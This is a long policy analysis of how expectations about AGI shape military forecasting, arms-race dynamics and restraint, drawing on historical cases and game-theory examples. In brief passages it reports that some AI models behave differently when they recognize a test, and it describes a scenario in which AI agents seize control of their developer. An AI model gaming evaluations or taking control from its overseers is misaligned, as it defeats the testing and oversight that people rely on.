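Lin, writing about weapons, and Ye Chaoyang, writing about AGI in *PLA Daily*, both cite Amara's law, the claim that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. If the law is reliable, a defense ministry can expect less than enthusiasts promise for the next few years.

### Is Amara's law a finding?

Electricity fits the law well. An 1889 publication described future engines that would deliver electric shocks "of infinite variety" on the battlefield, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 electricity would have made guns and explosives obsolete. The electric weapons never arrived, but militaries used electricity in searchlights, gun controls, telephones and radio, and by the 1940s in radar.

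GPS fits this pattern less well. The first satellite went up in 1978, but the system was not fully operational until 1995. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon had so few military receivers that troops carried commercial ones, and it switched off the error it had been adding to the civilian signal. GPS was slow to transform war, but the auditors who criticized the program in 1977 still expected too little of it.

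The pattern does have a plausible cause. People who expect linear growth will at first overestimate, and later underestimate, anything that grows exponentially. Suppose 1% of an army's units use a new device and the share doubles every three years, while planners expect it to rise by three percentage points a year. After six years the planners expect 19%, but the true figure is 4%. After eighteen years they expect 55%, but the true figure is 64%.

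Many technologies are not overrated at first and underrated later, and people remember the ones that were. The Navy overrated the railgun and then cancelled it, so there has been no later period in which it could be underrated. Admiral Leahy underrated the atomic bomb only weeks before it worked. Submarines went from the first modern boats in about 1900 to substantial fleets in all the leading navies by 1913.

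Amara also gave no dates, so hardly any outcome counts against the law. If a technology disappoints, its supporters can say that the long run has not arrived. A real test would collect all the forecasts people made in, say, 1990, including those since forgotten, and score the ones that looked five and twenty-five years ahead. Kott and Perconti came close, but they did not penalize forecasters for failing to foresee something, which is the long-run error Amara had in mind. For now the law is a saying with a sensible mechanism behind it, and an officer can't use it to judge whether AI, some fifteen years after the breakthroughs in deep learning, is still in its short run.

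### Broad and late effects

*Engines of power*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Ding and Dafoe, gives a better argument for expecting delay. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on other inventions to produce its benefits. They argue that such a technology changes armed forces through many scattered applications and more productive factories, and that its largest effects come decades after the invention. They call this a general-purpose military transformation.

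Their main case is electricity. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio sets by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skilled workers. Shortly before the First World War, private employers paid a skilled electrician about $100 a month, while the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40.

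Russia shows how much the electrical industry mattered. Its forces jammed Japanese radios in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat, yet in 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines. Ding and Dafoe take this as a sign that Russia's weak electrical industry was to blame, rather than general backwardness. The comparison is imperfect because it sets the army's failure at Tannenberg against the navy's submarines.

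If AI follows electricity's timeline, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. This date depends heavily on the starting point. Ding and Dafoe count from the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s, but someone who counted from the first electronic computers would get a date that passed long ago. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that they have only one case, and cite evidence that the delay has been getting shorter with each new technology.

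Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, reaches a similar view with a different argument. Dumbacher argues that AGI is an information technology, closer to the internet or radio than to a bomb, and has no military effect until somebody connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a water plant. This is a useful corrective to talk of wonder weapons. But Dumbacher also says AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its uses were transparent, which seems backwards, because surprise usually comes from what a rival can't see. Much of the hardware is also already networked, so an AGI that broke into a power company's network would not need anyone to build it a weapon.

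### Could AGI shorten the delay?

The best reply to all this is that AGI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption and invent many of the complementary technologies. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a group of AI researchers and forecasters who expect superintelligence to skip the decades that electricity and the internet took, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into ten years. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that surpasses the top geniuses in 90% of fields. If so, the second kind would probably arrive before the first had finished spreading, when a military service could still be writing its manual for the first.

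How much time AI saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a forty-year delay consists of 15 years of invention, 10 of training, 10 of reorganization and 5 of manufacturing. If AI makes invention and training ten times as fast, the total falls to 17.5 years. Making them a thousand times as fast only brings it down to about 15, because manufacturing still takes 5 years and reorganization, which senior officers may resist, still takes 10.

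But war can remove the admirals' objections. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, says that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15–20% of the time, but more than 80% of the time after about half an hour's training if AI steers the last few hundred meters, where jamming is worst. Some of these figures may come from the companies that build the systems, and this is one narrow use. Even so, the 2050s now seem too late for AI's first large military effects, though they may still be about right for when armed forces have fully reorganized around it.

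### The record of AI forecasts

Almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, according to Todd (2026), who scored eighteen months of forecasts in October. This contradicts a common view, described by Muehlhauser (2016), that people have repeatedly overhyped AI and so current forecasts should be marked down. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

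Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen. Over this period, an official would have made more accurate forecasts by believing them and adding a year than by discounting their claims, though discounting them would have been reasonable because they sell AI.

Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favours that argument, although Todd judges those forecasts too slow as well. The misses are also not independent, because faster progress raises mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together. A dozen misses may therefore reflect a single underestimate of the pace of progress.

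Other people have scored other forecasts and got different answers:

- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their worst miss, 20 percentage points too low, was on a cybersecurity test, the one nearest to military use.
- AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September and counted one as correct. One of the failures was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
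- Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an older survey of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones and judged the overall result "just right".

Whether past AI predictions look too high depends on which ones are sampled. Collections of loud predictions turn up hype, while numerical forecasts of test scores have been accurate or too low. Amara's law has the same selection problem. The numerical forecasts are the better guide to the narrow question of what models will be able to do, and they don't support automatically assuming that predictions of AI capabilities are too high.

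### The revisions of November 2026

Several forecasters then moved their dates sharply, mainly in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

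Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup this large by November a chance of under 4%. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" at the earliest and now expects it by 2030. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at a US government institute, put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Croxton (2026) reported the change to military readers in the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

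Much of the movement traces back to one study of one company, so these are not four separate pieces of evidence. The study's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI, but when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best models, the answers implied a speedup of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where data is hard to collect. War is one of those fields, as the Chinese engineers' complaints about combat data show.

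Wiblin (2026) reports that expected dates for AGI moved closer in early 2025 and further away later that year. A ministry would do better to plan for a range of dates than to rewrite its plans after each shift. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think even the lower probability justifies a serious plan.

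### Why capability does not settle military effect

Even if the shortest of these forecasts is right, the time until an AI system has some ability is different from the time until it affects the physical world, as *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. People who forecast abilities well have a worse record on questions closer to physical effects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of the scenario's technical predictions came true, including chatbots that turn into agents, but the surge of AI propaganda was much smaller than Kokotajlo had feared. Military effects depend on enemies and governments, so forecasts of them belong with the failed prediction about propaganda.

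Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the fullest case that AGI's effects would be modest. An enemy can limit the advantage of intelligence by acting unpredictably. If a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and picks by tossing a coin, an attacker who doesn't know which is guarded gets through half the time, however intelligent. Enemies would also attack the equipment that gave AGI its advantage, so the need to replace losses would limit how hard it could fight. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks that threatened a great power's survival, and a conquered population might still refuse to be governed.

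Using a coin toss to choose which pass to defend only protects a defender who can hide the result. An AGI that greatly improved sensors would let the attacker see which pass was empty. Weisiger also relies on isolated networks to limit AGI's cyberattacks, but the Stuxnet program reached machines with no internet connection. The argument is stronger on conquest and nuclear deterrence than on how well computers can resist attack.

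### AGI beside the earlier cases

| | Nuclear weapons | Guided weapons | Cyber operations | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the best evidence | Government laboratories and planners | Air forces | Secret units and some security companies | Private companies |
| How often people can test it | Many test explosions, almost no use in war | Thousands of combat strikes | Rarely, and seldom in the open | Constantly on computers, rarely in war |
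| How quickly it changes | Over years | Over years, though jamming can work within months | Overnight, if the defender fixes a flaw | Several new leading models a year |
| What rivals can see | Tests and large sites | Results in combat | Very little | Published models and data centers |
| Whether it might act against its owner | No | No | It can spread by accident | Possibly |

The change in the first row can make it harder for a government to check a claim. Butt could check Bomber Command's claims because the government that wanted the check owned the photographs. Anthropic let METR see its evidence, then redacted most of what METR found most informative from the version readers saw, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could tell readers that redactions existed, which is more than many weapons programs have allowed, but a defense ministry that wants to check the conclusion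 has to get the evidence from the company.

Frequent testing also helps less than one would expect. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, which bombsights could not do.

The last row has no real precedent. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's scenario, which begins with a swarm of AI agents taking control of the company that built them. The lack of precedent is not reassuring, because no earlier weapon could have done this.

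### Which errors are likely to recur

Officers will probably repeat the nuclear planners' habit of relying on what they can measure. Planners had blast tables, and an officer who has a benchmark score may likewise stop asking how the model would help supply a brigade. Officers will also tend to think of weapons first, as people did with electricity, and pay too little attention to communications, logistics and factories. Analysts are already misjudging rivals, as they have before. Nardo notes that the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had China centralizing its AI laboratories by mid-2026, as a government racing for AGI might, but DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors still work independently.

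Leahy's error, disbelief that a technology can work at all, is less likely to last with AGI because any officer can try a current model. Estimates of what AI can do may still lag behind the models that companies have not released. Military services are also less likely to wait decades for evidence about feasibility, but they could wait that long for evidence about war between great powers.

Mistakes about whether a military can control an AGI would be new, and the usual protection against a disappointing weapon would not work against them. The Navy limited its losses on the railgun by buying very little of it and keeping its ordinary guns. But a service that misjudges whether it can control an AGI loses more the more widely it has adopted the system, and it will adopt the system most widely if the system performs as well as its supporters promised.

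## How expectations can start or speed an arms race

When the Navy overestimated the railgun, it only lost some money. A government's overestimate of AGI could spread to a rival, which may notice the spending, guess at the reason and spend more itself. Both would then be in a race that neither had wanted, and each could cite the other's spending as proof that it had been right to start.

### From a belief to a race

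An arms race usually begins when officials expect a first-mover advantage, the benefit a state gains by acquiring a technology before its rivals. If they expect a large advantage, they start to fear that a rival will get it, so they spend money to stay ahead. The rival's analysts see the spending and have to work out its purpose. If they see it as a threat, their government responds, and the first government takes the response as confirmation of its fear.

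The American debate about AGI already contains most of these steps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The paper also quotes President Trump making the argument more briefly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

People can come to fear a rival's lead by comparing only national programs. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a Washington policy group, pointed out that China had at least two national programs openly aiming at AGI, while the United States had none by name. The Chinese programs were two research institutes in Beijing. The comparison leaves out OpenAI, Google and the other American companies that were spending far more. People can also worry when they believe their own country is ahead. Defense One (2026)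 reported that in July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul said China was "three to five months behind us", which he did not consider very long.

The rival's intentions are even harder to judge than its progress. In a speech that same month, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, took this as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in the AI race. Xi may have meant that, but leading a global order could also mean writing its rules or hosting its meetings.

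Chinese analysts have the same problem in reverse when they try to work out what the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is for. An American who knows that only the office's name changed can discount the change, but an analyst in Beijing who did the same would have to justify that judgment if it turned out to be wrong.

Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is stronger, and both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

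### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The other state responds, and the first may end up no safer than before. This can happen even if neither state wants a war.

In his classic 1978 account of the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress alarms neighboring countries less than a tank division does because it can't move. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's power grid can also find flaws in a rival's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage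 and colleagues, that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical.

Not every arms race is a security dilemma, though. If a state wants to dominate its rival, the rival's alarm is justified and reassurance won't help. Britain, for example, rearmed in the 1930s in response to a real threat from Germany.

### MIRV and the last move

American planners wanted MIRVs, multiple warheads that let one missile strike several targets, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The Soviets were building such a defense around Moscow, and some American analysts suspected that a much larger system, the Tallinn line, was another. The Tallinn line turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, so the Americans had justified MIRVs partly by misreading its purpose, much as Jervis would have expected.

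The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. Two years later it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defenses to two sites each. The treaty removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers and let the Soviets keep more than the Americans had. The Soviet advantage seemed tolerable while only the Americans had MIRVs.

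Herbert York's fallacy of the last move hurt the United States here, because the launcher agreement was a good deal only until the Soviets had MIRVs of their own. They tested their version in 1973 and began deploying it within about two years. Their largest missile eventually carried up to ten warheads, compared with three on the main American one, so the agreement allowed them to put more warheads on land-based missiles than the United States could.

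Putting several warheads on each missile made both sides nervous because one missile could then destroy several of the other side's. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up its whole force to destroy 500 missiles. With ten per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos using 200 missiles and keep 800. The other side could still have retaliated from submarines, so a first strike never looked safe, but planners on each side had a new reason to worry about waiting to launch.

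Some people saw this coming, and in April 1970 the Senate voted by a large majority to urge a mutual halt to new strategic weapons. Kissinger, who was national security adviser at the time of the vote, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully.

American restraint might not have stopped the Soviets. Harold Brown, the defense secretary from 1977 to 1981, complained that they kept building whether or not the Americans did. If Brown was right, American officials had even less excuse for planning as though the Soviets would not develop MIRVs.

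An official who expects AGI to bring a permanent advantage is making a similar bet. It is a good bet only if the first state to build AGI could use it to stop others from catching up, and nobody knows how likely that is.

### A two-state game

This game uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic. Two states each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. Let *p* be the probability the states assign to being first bringing a decisive advantage. If it does, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI. Each side's expected loss from disaster is 30 if one state races and 50 if both do. If both race, each state's expected gains and losses from the contest cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from disaster.

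A state that races alone therefore expects 100*p* − 30, and a state that holds back while its rival races expects −100*p* − 30.

| What one state expects if | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | −20 | −5 | +10 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −40 | −55 | −70 |
| Both race | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Below *p* = 0.2, holding back is best for each state whatever its rival does. Above 0.3, racing is always best for each state, even though both would do better if both held back (a prisoner's dilemma). Between 0.2 and 0.3, each state prefers to match the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. At 0.25, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. At 0.28, that threshold falls to 20%.

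One government's overestimate can draw both into a race. If one believes that *p* is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.25, the first races whatever the other does, and the second races in response. Each ends up with a payoff of −50. If *p* was actually 0.1, both took this loss pursuing an advantage that was always unlikely.

The game leaves out a great deal. Real governments can race a little, change their minds, spy on each other, or steal the winner's model. They also disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and neither fully controls the companies that do much of the work in its country.

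### How RAND's models compare

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, built a more general version. In their model exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Racing is always best when:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

Here *A* is what the first country to build AGI gains and *B* is what the second gains. The probability that a careful country wins against a fast one is *x*, and *c* is each country's expected loss from disaster. The left side is what a country gains by speeding up while its rival stays careful. If *x* is 0.2 and *A* − *B* is 100, a country gains 30 by speeding up, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 30. If *c* is more than 30, each country wants to match the other.

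The invented game fits this formula, with *x* equal to zero and a gap of 200*p*, except that Abraham and colleagues assume a disaster does the same harm whether one country races or both do. Under that assumption, a country that expects its rival to race has no safety reason to hold back, because the rival has already created the danger. In the invented game, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does if *p* is below 0.2, but RAND's model has no such case. Two careless programs are probably more dangerous than one, and the RAND researchers list equal harm among the assumptions that later work could change.

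They also assume that both governments have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it excludes mistakes like the missile gap, in which one side feared a lead that the other knew it didn't have.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI seems far off, because both countries can expect to benefit from careful development for many more rounds. Suppose racing is tempting enough that each country needs some yearly benefit to keep cooperating. If its chance of reaching AGI in a given year rises from 10% to 50%, that benefit has to be nine times as large. Even a mistaken forecast that AGI is near can therefore speed up a race.

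Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the possibility of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. Since the two RAND papers reach different results on repetition, a ministry should use such models to find out which of its assumptions matter rather than to predict what China will do.

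### What people chose in RAND's exercises

In the Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, Predd and colleagues had players act as presidential advisers. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion, and the group recommended a course of action to the president.

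Players often favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving AI companies access to classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed in a large first-mover advantage recommended the most aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

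This fits the two-state game quite well, because people's recommendations depended on how they weighed a disaster against losing the race. The players also wanted a way to find out quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage, which corresponds to a better estimate of *p* in the two-state game.

RAND's players came from government, research, technology companies and industry. Girven, who described the wider program for RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people a session. The players discussed an invented crisis, and the program's stated purpose is to prepare officials, not to predict their behavior. The exercise also had no comparison group that faced the American company's request without the Chinese program, so it can't show how much the fear of China changed anyone's advice, as the randomized Cyber Command survey might have done.

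RAND's series includes another scenario, Cyber Surprise. Girven listed it among the exercises whose results RAND would publish after Two Moonshots, so the first report doesn't include the Cyber Surprise players' choices. Comparing the two exercises would be useful if it showed whether people who disagree about AGI in general also disagree about a particular attack.

### Attacking before the rival wins

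A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. If a government expects a rival's AGI to leave it helpless, it may prefer fighting now to surrendering in three years, so the belief alone is enough to create the danger of an attack. In the 2025 collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons, because the enemy can use decoys and nobody can rehearse such an attack. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who fear such an attack might strike first even if Fearon is right.

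Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state that made a bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centers. They argued that this threat could be stabilizing, because a state that expects sabotage doesn't have much reason to make a bid. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

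Detection is a serious problem for the proposal. A dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one, whereas a bomber's arrival is unmistakable. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid, and that its opponent's intelligence service raises the alarm 80% of the time if the bid is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Only about 30% of alarms would then be correct, so most of the sabotage would hit projects that posed no such threat. The warning might also come too late if AI were improving itself quickly.

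Sabotage might not work either. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear program is still disputed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret program. A country whose data center fails for unexplained reasons may likewise build more of them in secret.

The danger of escalation is worse, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Suppose a rival's decisive lead would do a state 100 units of harm, and a strike would halve the chance of that lead. Even if the state is certain that the rival will otherwise succeed, the strike prevents only 50 units of expected harm. A 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that does 1,000 units of harm would cancel that benefit.

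Governments also seem to discuss preventive attacks much more often than they carry them out. Truman rejected attacking the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. The Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear sites in 1963 but did not attack, and China tested a bomb the next year. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly pulling ahead. The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

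Even talking about a preventive attack can alarm a rival. In August 2026 CNAS advised the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Eight days later, probably in response, Wilkins (2026) published *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. That headline is much more warlike than the article's summary, which mentioned only drills. Chinese officials can't be sure that the United States doesn't intend to do what it rehearses, even though governments rehearse many things they never intend to do.

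Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI program: making it harder to damage, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better than attacking. Threats of retaliation are least credible against hidden sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

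### The case for racing

Underestimating AGI could also be disastrous. If the rival is already racing, holding back may leave a state exposed without preventing the race. In the game at *p* = 0.4, a state that wrongly believes *p* is 0.1 holds back while its rival races, and gets −70 instead of the −50 it could have had by racing. American analysts in 1948 were too relaxed about the Soviet bomb, and a similar mistake about AGI might leave much less time to recover.

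The stakes matter as much as the probability. Suppose a government thinks that winning would be worth five times as much as the game assumes and that losing would be five times as bad, perhaps because it expects the winner to impose a dictatorship. Racing is then always its best choice when *p* is above 0.06, so it can favor racing while thinking a decisive advantage very unlikely. A lower estimate of *p* may not be enough to change its mind, so a critic has to argue about how bad losing would be or about the risk of disaster.

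A lead could also give a country time to be cautious. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months testing its model and still be first, while a country level with its rival would fall behind. This is a good argument for having a lead only if the leader stops to test. McCaul treated a lead of three to five months as a reason for concern, and a government that feels that way is unlikely to spend half of that lead on testing.

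Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because neither side knows what the other has and each can easily miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Brundage's argument is stronger unless governments can explain why they would share more information while racing, since they have shared less in most races.

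The American decision to race Germany to the atomic bomb was reasonable, because waiting for proof would have been reckless. But the program continued even after the United States learned that Germany had no bomb, so a government that decides to race should also decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down.

### Does "arms race" fit a contest between companies?

In an ordinary arms race, two hostile states build weapons in response to each other, but most of the money in AI comes from companies building products in response to other companies. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Google's most immediate competitors were nearby companies, and it would have had to compete with them even if China had no AI industry.

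Analysts also disagree about whether Beijing is racing to AGI at all, although CNAS finds that AGI is rising among China's AI priorities. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes American policymakers and think tanks for treating the competition as a race that one country wins outright by reaching AGI.

The term "arms race" fits some parts of the contest better than others. The Pentagon and the PLA are each buying military AI with the other in mind, and the United States restricts chip exports partly to slow China's progress. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, which overstates the US government's control today. But a frightened government could steer them, and the players in Two Moonshots quickly thought of ways to do so, including public money and secret data.

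Companies also have a reason to encourage the comparison, because if AI is an arms race, rules that slow an AI company become a threat to national security. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may sincerely believe this, but the policy would also help Meta.

For now, the competition is more accurately described as a commercial race that includes a military one than as an arms race. It could become an arms race if either government took charge of its leading laboratories and directed them against the other. A government that already thinks it is in an arms race has more reason to do that.

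## How expectations can support restraint

Expectations can also lead a government to forgo a weapon. Officials may believe that the weapon will not help them, that rivals will soon have it too, that it endangers the country that builds it, or that rivals will hold back if their own country does. Three American decisions from the Cold War tested these beliefs, although cost, politics and the difficulty of detecting cheating also influenced each decision.

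### Biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defense. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return.

The staff of the National Security Council had set out the reasoning in a summary the month before. The staff accepted that the weapons would work, since a small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But nobody could confine the effects or predict them well, and an attack would take time to make anyone ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have achieved the attack's purpose already. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

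The review began for political reasons. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review because he expected growing public criticism. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. The day after the announcement, he had Henry Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have done it. Cost explains little of the decision, because the weapons were cheap.

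The best evidence that belief mattered is that Nixon gave up only the weapons that nearly all his advisers considered useless. The same review covered nerve gas and tear gas, which drew much the same criticism, but he kept a stock of nerve gas for retaliation and went on using tear gas. The Pentagon thought nerve gas could deter a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, and American troops were using tear gas in Vietnam.

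The 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Wampler thinks American behavior fed Soviet suspicions. The CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's order. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* had required an annual review of the remaining research, but the review evidently missed the stock. Congress exposed it in 1975, however, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so the news could only have confirmed an existing suspicion. Soviet officers may also have valued the weapons more than Americans did.

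The Soviet program is also a test of whether believing that a weapon endangers its owner leads to restraint. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat and continued the program.

The United States continued to forgo biological weapons despite Soviet cheating because American officials did not think they needed them. Restraint would have been much harder to maintain if those officials had expected biological weapons to decide a war.

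### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, J. Robert Oppenheimer's panel considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present were against it. The bomb's power had no obvious upper limit, and six of them feared it would become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought a foreign test would probably be detectable, so the pledge would not depend entirely on trust.

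The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in January 1950 that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. They also feared that if the United States renounced it, other countries would see this as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons, and they thought it foolish to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another.

On January 31, 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he approved work on an American one within minutes. The advisers were right, and Soviet physicists had already started. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested one of similar design in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

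That counts against the pledge, but nobody tried it. Herbert York later argued that the United States could safely have waited for a Soviet test, because its atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. His argument depends on detecting a rival's test and having time to respond. With AGI, a government might not be able to do either.

One of the six, Lee DuBridge, was Nixon's science adviser twenty years later and urged the president to renounce biological weapons. This time the defense secretary agreed with him, and his side won.

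### Missile defense, 1972

In September 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defense of its cities, the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel it out. If stopping a warhead costs $2 million and adding one costs $1 million, the attacker can cancel every dollar of defense for 50 cents. But in the same speech, under pressure from Congress and the generals, he announced a thin defense against China.

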